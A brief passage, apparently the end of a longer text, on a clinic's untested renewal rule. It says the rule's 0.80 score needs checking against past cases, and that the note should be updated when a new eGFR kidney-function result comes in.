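Nobody has tested these versions, and the 0.80 is useful only if about 80% of similar renewals turn out to be right. The clinic would have to check that against past cases before relying on the rule. The clinic should also replace the note when a new eGFR result arrives.
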